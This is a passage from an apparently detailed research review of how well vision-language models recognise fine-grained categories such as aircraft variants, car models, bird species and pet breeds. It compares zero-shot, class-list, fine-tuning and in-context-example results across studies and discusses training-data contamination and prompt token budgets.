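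GPT-4o leads EVA-02 by six images, though, and the lead depends on the mix of species. GPT-4o identified all 65 domestic ferrets but only 5 of the 28 polecats, while EVA-02 identified 39 of the ferrets and 23 of the polecats. With the four species weighted equally, EVA-02 leads by about 86% to 78%. The other three LVLMs in this test identified at most one polecat each. The European polecat is the ancestor of the domestic ferret and looks very much like it, so telling them apart is the kind of distinction that fine-grained recognition requires. Correcting the labels removed a real disadvantage for the LVLMs here, but it also showed that they almost never named the polecat.

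### Answers that are right but too general

If a model calls a water lily a "flower", it hasn't made a mistake, but it also hasn't done the task. For LVLMs without a class list, this is among the commonest outcomes. Conti, Mancini and colleagues (2025), in *On Large Multimodal Models as Open-World Image Classifiers*, tested free naming with 13 LVLMs on ten datasets and scored each answer in four ways:

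- Text inclusion is 1 if the label occurs in the answer and 0 otherwise, so "flower" gets 0.
- Llama inclusion is 1 if a small language model, Llama 3.2, judges that the answer fits the label. "Flower" can get 1, just as "food" did for a Caesar salad.
- Semantic similarity is the cosine between the text vectors of the whole answer and the label, so "flower" gets partial credit.
- Concept similarity compares the label with each part of the answer and keeps the highest value, so a long sentence around the right name does no harm.

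On Cars and Aircraft, scores differ widely between these measures. Qwen2-VL 7B scored 0.8% on text inclusion and 63.0% on Llama inclusion. A small LLaVA-OneVision model had the highest Llama inclusion of the 13 models, 76.7%, but a text inclusion of 0.0% and the lowest concept similarity. Its answers were mostly too broad to identify the car or aircraft, so the 76.7% does not mean it was nearly as accurate as a trained classifier.

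Conti and colleagues therefore combined Llama inclusion with concept similarity to separate specific answers from generic ones, among both correct and wrong answers. Between 30% and 60% of the wrong answers were less serious errors than they appeared, because they named something else visible in the photograph.

A taxonomy allows a more exact form of partial credit. Snæbjarnarson, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy-Aware Evaluation of Vision-Language Models*, place both the answer and the label on a tree of categories. Let A(v) be the set containing category v and everything above it. For an answer p and a label y, averaged over all images,

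hierarchical precision = |A(p) ∩ A(y)| / |A(p)|,

hierarchical recall = |A(p) ∩ A(y)| / |A(y)|.

Suppose the correct answer is "water lily", on a tree that runs from organism to plant to flower to water lily. The answer "flower" has a precision of 3/3 and a recall of 3/4. "Rose", if it sits next to water lily on the tree, gets 3/4 on both. Precision falls when the answer contains something false, and recall falls when it leaves something out. On iNaturalist 2021, LLaVA came last of eight models by exact match but had high precision, because its answers were general. GPT-4's answers were more specific and more often false.

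Free-text answers are hard to place on the tree of categories. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues placed 416 answers by hand and compared automatic methods against those placements. Exact string matching found the right category for 17.5% of the answers, and the best method found it for 47.1%. Many of the misplaced answers were close to the right category, but a species-level accuracy based on such a mapping would be unreliable.

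A model could answer too generally because it lacks the specific knowledge or because it tends to answer broadly. When Conti and colleagues named the domain in the question, for example by asking "What type of flower is in this image?" instead of asking about an object, an average of 12.5% of the generic answers became specific. Adding only "Be specific" increased the number of wrong answers.

Angheben, Berasi and colleagues (2026), in *Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification*, measured how specific Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers were, using a larger language model as the grader. On Cars and Aircraft, 74.5% of the answers were correct but generic, and only 3.9% gave the exact name. Telling the model to be specific raised the share of exact names to 12.5%, but also raised the share of wrong answers from 8.1% to 11.0%. When the model answered each question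 64 times and only the best answer counted, it gave the exact name for 30.6% of the images. The last figure probably overstates what the model knows, because picking the best answer requires the true label. A model that guesses at random among ten plausible names would almost certainly hit the right one within 64 tries.

The training experiment by Angheben and colleagues is better evidence. They trained the model on 3,000 bird photographs, rewarding it for answers that were as specific as it could make them without being wrong. On Cars and Aircraft, exact names in a single try rose from 3.9% to 25.2%, but wrong answers also rose, from 8.1% to 14.5%. The training included no cars or aircraft, so the model must already have been able to name many of them.

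## How much does a general model recognise with no examples?

Given only a list of class names, a good contrastive model can identify cars almost as accurately as a trained classifier, but the same model gets only about one aircraft in five right. LVLMs are also uneven, and many are less accurate than the contrastive model that supplied their vision encoder. Their better scores may not count as recognition without dataset-specific training, because these datasets have been public for years and may have been in the models' training data.

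### Class names compared with training

The effect of training is easiest to measure on a contrastive model, because researchers can test it with the class names alone and then fine-tune the same model on the labelled images. Venkataramanan and colleagues did both with CLIP and SigLIP, the predecessor of SigLIP 2. The table gives accuracies in percent for the largest CLIP they tested and a SigLIP about half its size. Stanford Dogs covers 120 breeds, and NABirds is another collection of North American birds.

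| Dataset | CLIP, names only | CLIP, fine-tuned | SigLIP, names only | SigLIP, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Cars | 73.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 | 96.0 |
| Stanford Dogs | 60.7 | 88.3 | 76.2 | 86.1 |
| CUB | 62.0 | 85.4 | 71.1 | 81.6 |
| NABirds | 53.4 | 85.4 | 50.8 | 77.3 |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 35.3 | 89.9 | 21.3 | 87.4 |

Fine-tuning SigLIP on thousands of labelled car images raises its accuracy by only 0.9 points, compared with 66 points on Aircraft and 10 and 27 on the two bird datasets. Accuracy on one dataset is also a poor guide to accuracy on another, since SigLIP beats CLIP by 22 points on cars but trails it by 14 on aircraft. SigLIP probably scores high on cars because online advertisements pair photographs of cars with the make, model and year, which is the information in the Stanford Cars labels. Captions that distinguish a 737-300 from a 737-400 are probably much rarer.

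### LVLMs with the full list of classes

Atabuzzaman, Zhang and Thomas (2025), in *Zero-Shot Fine-Grained Image Classification Using Large Vision-Language Models*, gave LVLMs the same closed-world task but added a written description of each class. The description of the crested auklet, for example, mentions its orange beak and the tuft of feathers on its head. The model saw the photograph and the whole numbered list of descriptions, and replied with a number. A second version of the test left the class names out of the descriptions. The table shows the percentage accuracy of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o4-mini, the second of which reasons at length before it answers.

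| Dataset | GPT-4o, descriptions only | GPT-4o, names and descriptions | o4-mini, descriptions only | o4-mini, names and descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Cars | 50.5 | 80.1 | 64.3 | 83.2 |
| Stanford Dogs | 50.0 | 74.2 | 58.3 | 71.7 |
| CUB | 35.0 | 70.5 | 48.5 | 67.2 |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 27.1 | 77.1 | 40.0 | 77.1 |
| Food-101 | 80.2 | 90.1 | 89.1 | 91.1 |

GPT-4o, given names and descriptions, is more than twice as accurate on Aircraft as CLIP given only names. It is about level with SigLIP on CUB and 15 points behind it on Cars. The better of the two OpenAI models on each dataset still trails the best trained classifiers by about 23 points on CUB, 19 on Aircraft, 14 on Cars and 7 on Food-101. The samples are small (1,000 photographs for CUB), but sampling error can't account for gaps of this size.

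Class names contribute much more than descriptions. Adding the names raises GPT-4o's accuracy by 50 points on aircraft and 35 on birds, so the model mostly relies on what it already associates with a name. Reasoning helps o4-mini match a photograph to a description without a class name, but when names are included, o4-mini does no better overall than GPT-4o.

Atabuzzaman and colleagues did not test names alone, so how much the descriptions add to the names is uncertain. They compared their descriptions with older ones on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. With the names present, the new descriptions gave accuracy 0.7 to 2.9 points higher than the older ones on cars, dogs, birds and aircraft. The gain on Food-101 was 30 points, but the older food descriptions seem to have been harmful, since the model did worse with those descriptions and the names (36.8%) than with the descriptions alone (50.7%).

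The descriptions also depend on labels, although the test counts as zero-shot. A large LVLM described ten photographs of each class, and a language model merged the ten texts into one. For CUB this takes 2,000 labelled photographs, about a third as many as in the official training split. A description also can't convey everything a photograph shows. *FieldGuideRAG* (2026) had an LVLM compare the query with a photograph of each candidate species, and found that the photographs provided evidence that names and descriptions did not.

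Smaller models also struggle with long lists. Qwen2.5-VL-7B identified only 15.2% of the CUB birds when it received all 200 names and descriptions at once. Its accuracy rose to 53.0% when Atabuzzaman and colleagues split the task into five-option questions. After the first question, each one offered the model its previous answer and four new classes, until it had considered every class. This method takes about 50 questions per photograph, but the result shows that the model could recognise many birds that it missed in the long list.

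In *From Glance to Focus*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that LVLMs often fail to use what they have learned. They took questions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B had answered wrongly, kept the right class and the class the model had chosen, and removed the other options or replaced them with irrelevant ones. Many of the answers became correct. However, this overstates how much the model had learned but not used, because guessing between the two plausible options would correct half the errors. Their full method is a fairer test because it shortens the list without access to the right answer. It also adds comparisons between easily confused classes. They report that it works on 13 benchmarks, with several LVLMs and no further training.

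### The gap between an LVLM and its own encoder

Ghosh and colleagues measured how much recognition is lost between the vision encoder and the LVLM's answer. They tested 15 LVLMs from 2023 and 2024, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, on Flowers, Pets, Food-101 and a difficult subset of ImageNet. Each question offered the right class and the four wrong ones that OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, ranked highest for that photograph.

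These distractors preserve most of the difficulty for a contrastive model. CLIP scored 75.2% on Flowers when choosing from all 102 names and 78.3% when choosing from five. The distractors come from a model very similar to CLIP, so they are probably hardest for CLIP, and the format should if anything favour the LVLMs.

Even so, Molmo averaged 68.4% on the four datasets, while CLIP, which supplied its encoder, averaged 86.7%. Correcting for guessing lowers these scores to about 60% and 83%. The best LVLM, Qwen2-VL, scored 87.9%, 4.6 points below its encoder, a stronger contrastive model called DFN-CLIP.

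General ability did not predict these results. CogVLM-Chat and LLaVA-NeXT-13B both averaged about 48% on eight general tests of image understanding, but they scored 77.3% and 58.1% on the fine-grained questions.

To find the source of the gap, Ghosh and colleagues ran 22 experiments based on LLaVA-1.5's two-stage training recipe. The first stage uses captioned images and normally trains only the connector between the vision encoder and the language model. The second trains the model to follow instructions and answer questions. The vision encoder stays frozen in both stages. The table shows the average effect of each change, in percentage points, except for the last row, which comes from a single comparison.

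| Change | Fine-grained questions | General questions |
|---|---|---|
| Newer language model (Qwen2 for Vicuna) | +7.5 | about +7.5 |
| Stronger encoder (DFN-CLIP for CLIP), with caption training | +4.5 | +1.2 |
| Stronger encoder, without caption training | +2.8 | −2.5 |
| Caption training of the connector, instead of none | +4.0 | +2.1 |
| Caption training of the language model as well as the connector | +5.5 | about 0 |
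| Long human-written captions instead of short web captions | −1.6 | +0.4 |
| Qwen2-VL's own instruction data instead of LLaVA's | +2.4 | +1.3 |

The newer language model brought the largest gain, but it helped just as much on general questions. Ghosh and colleagues attribute the improvement to better knowledge of the options, because even the weaker models answered in the right format. The gain varied by subject. With the CLIP encoder and web captions, the newer language model raised accuracy on Pets from 45.3% to 56.6% and on Food-101 from 67.1% to 76.9%, but lowered it on Flowers from 50.0% to 46.9%. Evidently, more knowledge in the language model does not help if the model cannot connect it with the image.

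The stronger encoder and the caption training of the language model mainly helped fine-grained recognition. The encoder's contribution depended on caption training, which lets the connector learn to pass on the new image vectors. Training the language model on the captions too probably helps because a small connector can't store the links between thousands of appearances and names. Longer captions, averaging 169 words instead of about 10, did not help. Much of the extra text may describe the scene without naming the exact kind of object in it.

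The combined changes raised the fine-grained score of a model with no caption training from 52.8% to 73.4%. When Ghosh and colleagues gave the base version of Qwen2-VL the same instruction training, it reached 85.5%. Most of the remaining 12-point gap comes from Pets and Flowers, where Qwen2-VL leads by about 20 and 19 points. It leads by only 5 points each on ImageNet and Food-101.

Ghosh and colleagues think the main cause is scale. Qwen2-VL trained on 1.4 trillion tokens (pieces of text or image), compared with 200 to 400 million in their own caption training. They could not test this. Qwen2-VL also has a different architecture, and its training data may have included more pictures of these flowers and pets, or the datasets themselves.

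### Is the weakness in seeing or in naming?

Yu and colleagues designed the FG-BMK benchmark to locate the weakness in existing models. Its extended version has 1.01 million questions on 280,000 images from 13 datasets. Yu and colleagues ask an LVLM questions about a photograph, and separately fit a linear probe to the same model's image vectors. If the probe can tell the classes apart but the LVLM answers badly, the vectors contain enough information and the problem lies in naming or knowledge. If the probe also does badly, the vectors may be inadequate.

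The table compares accuracy on multiple-choice questions with that of the linear probe, both in percent. MTARSI contains overhead remote-sensing images of 27 types of aircraft, and SkinCon contains photographs of skin conditions.

| Model | FGVC-Aircraft, choice / probe | MTARSI, choice / probe | SkinCon, choice / probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 58.8 / 62.5 | 60.3 / 94.8 | 41.8 / 81.3 |
| InternVL3 | 85.5 / 45.4 | 64.1 / 88.7 | 60.8 / 69.7 |
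| Qwen2.5-VL | 94.8 / 62.1 | 70.1 / 93.2 | 60.8 / 70.9 |
| Qwen3-VL | 92.3 / 55.7 | 71.3 / 96.0 | 66.5 / 72.5 |

On MTARSI, the probes separate the aircraft types very well, but the LVLMs often choose the wrong name. This is strong evidence of a naming problem, because the probes must choose among all 27 types while the LVLMs choose only from the options in the question. Yu and colleagues suggest that such images and their names are rare in the training data. Fine-tuning on specialised images greatly improved the answers, which supports this explanation.

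On FGVC-Aircraft, three of the four LVLMs (all but LLaVA-1.5) score higher than the probes on their own image vectors, so Yu and colleagues conclude that the image vectors are the bottleneck on this dataset. This conclusion is less secure because the LVLMs again chose from a short list of apparently easy options. When Atabuzzaman and colleagues put all the names and descriptions in one prompt, the same Qwen2.5-VL-7B identified only 40.0% of the aircraft. The probe scored 62.1%, so the model probably has a naming problem with ordinary aircraft photographs too.

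Some information is also lost in the connector. Yu and colleagues fitted probes to LLaVA's image vectors before and after the connector. Accuracy fell from 79.8% to 73.2% on CUB and from 87.6% to 83.9% on Cars, and the average drop over five datasets was 3.4 points. LLaVA's caption data may be partly responsible, since a typical caption describes "a small brown bird drinking water from a puddle" without naming the species. When Yu and colleagues retrained the connector on text that named the exact category, probe accuracy rose by 1.9 points on CUB and 1.7 on Cars. After fine-tuning, the complete LVLM with this connector gained only about one point, so connector losses explain a small part of the overall gap.

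Missing knowledge is a separate problem. On true/false questions about bird species, LLaVA's accuracy ranged from nearly 90% for some species to about 30% for others, below the 50% expected from guessing. After fine-tuning with equal numbers of images per species, it did well on all of them, so the model was able to learn the difficult species but had not done so before fine-tuning.

Weak knowledge also makes a model easy to mislead. Yu and colleagues added a false hint to the prompt, such as a remark that the bird seemed to be a black-footed albatross. Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on true/false questions about CUB fell from 71.5% to 28.7%, and its accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell from 74.0% to 63.0%. Prompt text can evidently outweigh the photograph, which matters for any method that puts labels in the prompt.

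Even with the labels, the LVLMs that Yu and colleagues fine-tuned were less accurate than specialised classifiers. On Stanford Dogs, a fine-tuned LVLM gave the right breed for 86.5% of images, compared with 90.5% for a linear probe on LVLM image vectors and 97.3% for the best specialised method.

### From the broad group to the species

Early LVLMs were far better at recognising broad categories than fine ones. Kim and Ji (2024), in *Finer*, found that GPT-4V recognised the broad group, such as birds, in every iNaturalist image they tested, but named the exact species in only 18.8% of them. LLaVA-1.5 named it in 1.6%. Kim and Ji scored the answers by string matching, so some correct ones may have counted as wrong. LLaVA-1.5 did better when given a written description of the species instead of the photograph, so it had some knowledge that it could use from text but not from an image.

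Newer models are much better, but their accuracy still declines towards the species level. In the extended FG-BMK, Yu and colleagues found this decline on CUB and iNaturalist 2021 for every model, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Even these models had trouble distinguishing closely related species.

Their tests of visible features help explain why. Between Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, accuracy rose from 47.2% to 61.2% on the colours of birds' body parts, from 56.1% to 65.0% on patterns, and from 71.8% to 86.0% on bill length. On shapes, such as those of the bill and tail, it fell slightly, from 48.8% to 47.2%. Some of the errors may come from CUB's feature labels, because the annotators were not always certain. But if the model really is this poor at judging shapes, it lacks evidence that birdwatchers use to separate similar species.

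*How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (Rayeed, Ma and colleagues, 2026) is the widest test of species naming. It used 100,000 photographs of 3,403 species, divided equally among ten groups of organisms, including arachnids and mosses. Eighteen openly available LVLMs, with up to 38 billion weights, had to name each organism at every level from phylum to species. Accuracy fell from 72% for the phylum to 12% for the scientific name. Larger models were more accurate than smaller ones mainly at the broad levels.

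Rayeed and colleagues also compared LVLMs with BioCLIP-2, a contrastive model specialised in living things. LVLM accuracy was 73.1% for the class (birds or insects, for example) and 26.9% for the scientific name, compared with 87.4% and 54.4% for BioCLIP-2. BioCLIP-2 may have had two advantages. It ranked a list of candidates, while the LVLMs had to produce the name themselves. It may also have trained on some of the test photographs, which come from TreeOfLife-200M, a collection introduced in the same paper as BioCLIP-2. The LVLMs answered without reasoning first, and the comparison included none of the leading closed models.

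A search in early December 2026 found no published fine-grained recognition scores for the strongest current models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 4. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, highlights computer use, software engineering and science. In its own tests of vision models, the company Roboflow (2026) measured GPT-6 Astra at 65.0% on object detection and 77.8% on reading text in images, but neither test requires naming a species or an aircraft variant. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a difficult reasoning benchmark, so results for older models may well underestimate what current ones can recognise.

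### Were the datasets in the training data?

Anyone can download these datasets with their labels, and a model's developers may have included them in its training data, deliberately or not. The consequences depend on which part the model saw:

- If it trained on the test photographs with their labels, a high score may only show that it memorised them.
- If it trained on the official training split, the score is a fair measure of accuracy, but it is the result of dataset-specific training. The developer did the training instead of the user.
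- If it learned from other captioned photographs of the same cars or birds, it needed no training on the dataset. It still learned from labels of a kind, written by the people who captioned the photographs.

There is little direct evidence about whether general models saw the test datasets during training. Yu and colleagues searched LLaVA's training data for the fine-grained categories in their tests and found them almost absent, so LLaVA's own training probably did not include the datasets. They conclude that its uneven knowledge of species came largely from its underlying language model. However, LLaVA's own training used only about 1.2 million examples, and its vision encoder came from CLIP, whose web training data could include photographs from the datasets. The search is also weak evidence about stronger models such as Qwen2.5-VL, which learned from more than a billion examples.

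A model's general performance would not reveal such training either. Yu and colleagues trained one version of InternVL on general instruction data and another on an equal mixture of general and fine-grained data. The second version named 83.8% of the CUB birds and 92.2% of the flowers without a list of options. It scored 65.0% on AI2D, a diagram-understanding test, while the version without fine-grained data scored 65.3%. Fine-tuning on the fine-grained data afterwards, instead of mixing it in, cut the AI2D score to 48.7%. A developer could therefore include these datasets in a model's training without visibly affecting its other abilities, although this experiment is not evidence that any particular developer has.

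Contamination is more likely to raise scores than to lower them, so the low scores are more trustworthy. SigLIP's 21.3% on Aircraft suggests that it was not trained extensively on that dataset's labels. Its 95.1% on Cars could come from training on ordinary car advertisements, on copies of the dataset on the web, or on both. The same doubt applies to Qwen2-VL's large lead on Flowers and Pets in Ghosh and colleagues' experiments.

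A good way to check whether a model's accuracy depends on having seen the test pictures in training would be to photograph the same classes again after its training ended, then compare its accuracy on the old and new pictures. The two sets must be equally difficult, since worse lighting or more distant subjects could also lower accuracy. Trained classifiers need the same check, because their encoders also learned from large image collections.

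Contamination could also make in-context learning seem less useful than it would be for an aircraft or species the model has never seen. If the model has already memorised the answers, labelled examples in the prompt can add little.

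## What do labelled examples in the prompt add?

Labelled examples can greatly improve an LVLM's accuracy if they resemble the query image. With 16 such examples in the prompt, Qwen2-VL's accuracy rose from 50% to 70% on aircraft variants and from 16% to 83% on cars. With 16 random examples, it fell below 3% on both. The gains come partly from the names the examples add to the prompt. Finding similar examples also requires a large set of labelled images.

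### Sixteen examples against a simple vote

Garosi and colleagues tested prompts with k = 4, 8 or 16 images, taken from a support pool with k images per class. They chose the images at random or retrieved them with CLIP ViT-B/32, a small version of CLIP. The question at the end of the prompt listed every class, and they counted an answer as correct if it contained the full class name.

The table gives accuracies in percent for k = 16. For comparison, it includes the retriever's own k-NN vote and results for CLIP ViT-L/14, a larger version of CLIP.

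| Method | Aircraft | Cars | Flowers | Pets | Food-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL 7B, no examples | 50.3 | 16.4 | 69.8 | 86.8 | 82.3 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B, 16 random examples | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.9 | 15.5 | 39.0 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B, 16 retrieved examples | 70.0 | 83.1 | 96.3 | 80.8 | 83.1 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (the retriever), vote | 29.0 | 54.5 | 85.8 | 61.8 | 67.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, class names only | 32.7 | 76.8 | 80.8 | 93.5 | 91.0 |
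| CLIP ViT-L/14, vote | 44.2 | 72.8 | 96.5 | 81.6 | 83.9 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, Tip-Adapter | 44.3 | 82.8 | 92.2 | 94.2 | 91.4 |

The clearest success is on Aircraft, where Qwen2-VL with retrieved examples beats the retriever's vote by 41 points and the best result from the larger CLIP by 26. It therefore can't have been repeating the most common label in its prompt. It must have used its general knowledge of aircraft, compared the photographs, or done both.

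On the other datasets, simpler methods do as well or better. Tip-Adapter matches Qwen2-VL on Cars, and a vote with the larger CLIP matches it on Flowers, where the difference is about five of 2,463 test images. On Food-101, the examples hardly help Qwen2-VL, and Tip-Adapter is eight points ahead of it.

On Pets, the examples lowered accuracy by six points. The retriever's vote gave the wrong breed for 38% of these animals, so many of the prompts were probably misleading. Tip-Adapter is less vulnerable because it also uses the class names. Its accuracy on Pets rose from 93.5% to 94.2%.

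These comparisons slightly favour the LVLM because Qwen2-VL's vision encoder comes from a stronger contrastive model than either version of CLIP in the table. A vote using Qwen2-VL's own image vectors would be a stricter test, but Garosi and colleagues report votes only for CLIP.

Across the study's ten datasets, which also cover scenes, textures and satellite images, Qwen2-VL with 16 retrieved examples averaged 79.0%, compared with 79.8% for Tip-Adapter with the larger CLIP. Garosi and colleagues conclude that LVLMs might serve as a drop-in replacement for contrastive models. However, Qwen2-VL was the best of the five LVLMs they tested, and the others did much worse on the two hardest datasets.

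| Model | Aircraft, no examples | Aircraft, 16 retrieved | Cars, no examples | Cars, 16 retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 50.3 | 70.0 | 16.4 | 83.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 48.5 | 60.8 | 17.3 | 69.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 51.6 | 29.7 | 14.8 | 52.4 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 6.8 | 23.7 | 6.5 | 47.2 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 14.7 | 28.8 | 3.3 | 34.2 |
| Retriever's vote | – | 29.0 | – | 54.5 |

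Only the two Qwen models clearly beat the vote. LLaVA-OneVision identified 51.6% of the aircraft without examples but only 29.7% with retrieved examples, which is almost exactly the vote's accuracy. It may just have been repeating labels from the prompt. According to *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026), it is still contested whether LVLMs learn from the example images at all.

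### How much of the gain comes from the names

Qwen2-VL's accuracy on Cars rose from 16.4% without examples to 83.1% with them, perhaps largely because the examples made it easier to choose from the list of 196 names. Sixteen retrieved examples draw attention to at most 16 of those names, often including the right one. A lack of knowledge about cars seems unlikely to explain the low scores without examples, which were below 18% for all five LVLMs, since the larger CLIP model identified 76.8% of the cars from the same names.

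An older experiment supports this explanation. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Manipulating the Label Space for In-Context Classification*, tested OpenFlamingo-3B, an early open LVLM. They computed the probability the model gave each class name, adjusted for the name's length, and picked the highest, rather than asking the model to choose from a written list. With a single random example in the prompt, which would rarely show the right type of car, the model identified 41.8% of the cars. This small model did much better than Qwen2-VL did with the full list.

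The length of the list can't be the only problem, though, because Qwen2-VL scored 48.9% on SUN397, which has 397 types of scene. Car names are long and very similar, and an answer that left out the year would count as wrong. A labelled example shows the exact form of the name, so it can help the model give the full name without making it any better at recognising the car.

In *Instruction Distillation*, Jindal, Pal and Chowdhury (2026) tested one of the same models, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, with no list of classes in the prompt. They retrieved examples from the full training set, again with CLIP ViT-B/32. In a second version, the prompt contained each retrieved image's class name and three short rules instead of the image itself. The LVLM had written these rules in advance for every training image. The rules covered what to look for, how to tell the class from similar ones, and how to avoid a common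 confusion.

The next table compares the results of Jindal's group with those of Garosi and colleagues for the same model. All figures are percentages, but Jindal's group averages accuracy over classes instead of images.

| Dataset | With list, no examples | With list, 16 images | No list, no examples | No list, 1 image | No list, 10 images | No list, 10 sets of rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
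| Aircraft | 48.5 | 60.8 | 28.3 | 47.9 | 62.2 | 55.4 |
| Flowers | 73.2 | 98.3 | 24.1 | 85.3 | 96.6 | 87.5 |
| Pets | 85.9 | 85.2 | 69.0 | 82.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 |
| Food-101 | 77.4 | 76.9 | 35.7 | 79.2 | 87.6 | 86.7 |

Without a list of class names, a single retrieved photograph raised accuracy on Flowers from 24.1% to 85.3%. One photograph can't teach a model to recognise 102 kinds of flower, so it must have helped mainly by supplying a likely name in the right wording. The rules, which came with the same names, achieved about 80% of the gain from ten photographs on Aircraft and 87% on Flowers. The photographs added another seven points on Aircraft and nine on Flowers, but only about one on Food-101. The effect of the names alone is uncertain because the rules also describe what the classes look like.

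The table also shows why examples seem to help on Pets in one study but not in the other. Jindal and colleagues started from 69.0% because their prompt had no list, and most of the rise to 91.3% only makes up for the missing list. The rest may come from their larger support pool, which offered closer matches than 16 images per breed.

The size of the example images also affects accuracy. To save memory, Garosi and colleagues shrank theirs to 224 × 224 pixels, which may hide details such as an airliner's windows. When Jindal and colleagues shrank their images to a similar size, accuracy with ten examples fell from 62.2% to 59.9% on Aircraft and from 96.6% to 93.2% on Flowers. Larger example images might therefore have raised Qwen2-VL's 70.0% accuracy on Aircraft by a few points.

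Combining photographs with rules can work better than using either alone, at least for a weaker model. Adding three sets of rules to five photographs raised Gemma-3-4B's accuracy on Aircraft from 40.1% to 46.5%, but Qwen2.5-VL gained only 0.4 points.

Examples can also help when the class names are uninformative. *Are In-Context Images Worth 10 Dimensions?* (de Senneville, Bou and colleagues, 2026) tested a small LVLM on photographs of three classes with invented labels such as "Baz". The model scored 34.4% with one example per class, about the same as guessing, but 82.4% with three. These tasks used three random classes from a dataset, which are usually easier to tell apart than a 737-300 and a 737-400.

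### Random examples

Random examples usually leave out the right class. If a support pool has the same number of images for each of C classes, the chance that n random images include the right class is about

1 − (1 − 1/C)ⁿ.

With 16 random examples, the chance that at least one shows the correct class is 15% for the 100 aircraft variants, 8% for the 196 car models and 36% for the 37 pet breeds. In Garosi and colleagues' experiment, Qwen2-VL's accuracy on Aircraft fell from 50.3% without examples to 11.1% with four random examples, 4.4% with eight and 2.3% with 16, even though the question still listed every class and the model could have ignored the examples. Garosi and colleagues suggest that irrelevant examples act as noise. The model may also have favoured the names in the examples over the rest of the list.

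Other models cope better. Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on Pets fell from 85.9% to 67.8% with 16 random examples, a much smaller loss than Qwen2-VL's.

Random examples sometimes help. In *Retrieving Counterfactuals Improves Visual In-Context Learning*, Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested four LVLMs on birds and flowers with 32 images in the prompt. The table shows the percentage accuracy of the larger model from each of two families.

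| Model and dataset | No examples | 32 random | 32 retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, CUB | 14.8 | 26.3 | 82.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B, CUB | 30.3 | 29.3 | 76.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, Flowers | 43.5 | 47.2 | 98.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B, Flowers | 67.5 | 71.3 | 96.4 |

The random examples may have helped by showing what kind of name the test expected, such as a species instead of just "bird". Retrieved examples were far better in every case. Chen and colleagues had found the same with OpenFlamingo-3B, using only two examples in the prompt. On CUB, the model scored 10.3% with random examples and 63.1% with retrieved ones, and on Cars, 49.6% and 79.6%.

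Xiong and colleagues did not report a k-NN vote, so we don't know how much the LVLMs added to the search. Their retriever was a much larger version of CLIP than the one in Garosi's experiment, so its vote would probably have been more accurate.

Even a good search can mislead the model. For a photograph of a magnolia warbler, the search returned mostly myrtle warblers, a similar species, and the LVLM gave the wrong name. Xiong's group therefore replaced half of the similar images with contrasting ones. The LVLM lists important features of the query, such as black head markings, and writes a caption that changes one of them. A second search then finds photographs that match the caption. This raised the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B on CUB from 65.4% to 72.0%, but Qwen2.5-VL 7B stayed at 82.2%, so contrasting examples seem to help mainly when the model is weak.

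### How many images fit in a prompt

Including photographs of every class would ensure that the right one is always in the prompt. However, all of them have to fit in the model's context window, the largest number of tokens it can process at once. If the window has W tokens, the query and question take q, and each labelled example takes t, the maximum number of examples is

n = (W − q) / t.

*Many-Shot In-Context Learning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (Jiang, Irvin and colleagues, 2024) gives context windows of 128,000 tokens for GPT-4o and one million for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The number of tokens per example, t, depends on the model and the image size. In Jindal and colleagues' experiments, a prompt took about 574 tokens without examples and 6,210 with ten, so each example added about 564. Shrinking the images reduced this to about 272. In *Parallel In-context Learning for Large Vision Language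 Models* (2026), prompts for LLaVA-OneVision 7B grew from 2,557 tokens without examples to 84,959 with 32, which implies about 2,575 per example.

The next table applies these token counts to context windows of both sizes. The last column shows how many tokens 16 photographs of each type of car would need.

| Type of example | Tokens per example | Examples in 128,000 tokens | Examples in 1 million tokens | Tokens for 3,136 car photographs |
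|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jindal's images, full size | 564 | about 225 | about 1,770 | 1.8 million |
| Jindal's images, shrunk | 272 | about 470 | about 3,680 | 0.9 million |
| LLaVA-OneVision's images | 2,575 | about 48 | about 390 | 8.1 million |

Each photograph takes 564 tokens, so one of each of the 196 cars would just fit in the smaller window, but 16 of each would not fit even in the larger one. One photograph of each of the 10,000 species in iNaturalist 2021 would take 5.6 million tokens. Retrieval keeps the prompt short however many classes there are, because 16 examples and the query need only about 9,600 tokens.

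More examples also bring diminishing returns. On a general test of in-context learning, *Parallel In-context Learning for Large Vision Language Models* reports that LLaVA-OneVision scored 56.9% with eight examples, 58.2% with 16 and 58.9% with 32.

### Hundreds of examples

When there are few enough classes, a long prompt can work without retrieval. Jiang and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 14 datasets with up to almost 2,000 examples in the prompt. They chose the examples at random, with an equal number from each class.

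Oxford-IIIT Pets was the only standard fine-grained dataset among the 14. The version tested had 35 of the 37 breeds, with 1,750 labelled images available as examples and 700 for testing. Gemini's accuracy rose from 85.3% without examples to 97.4% with them, and GPT-4o's rose from 83.1% to 94.1%. The scores with examples are the best over several prompt sizes, so they may be slightly too high. Still, Gemini's score is within the 97.0% to 98.7% range that linear probes reach on all 37 breeds, which makes this the best evidence that examples in a prompt can match a trained classifier.

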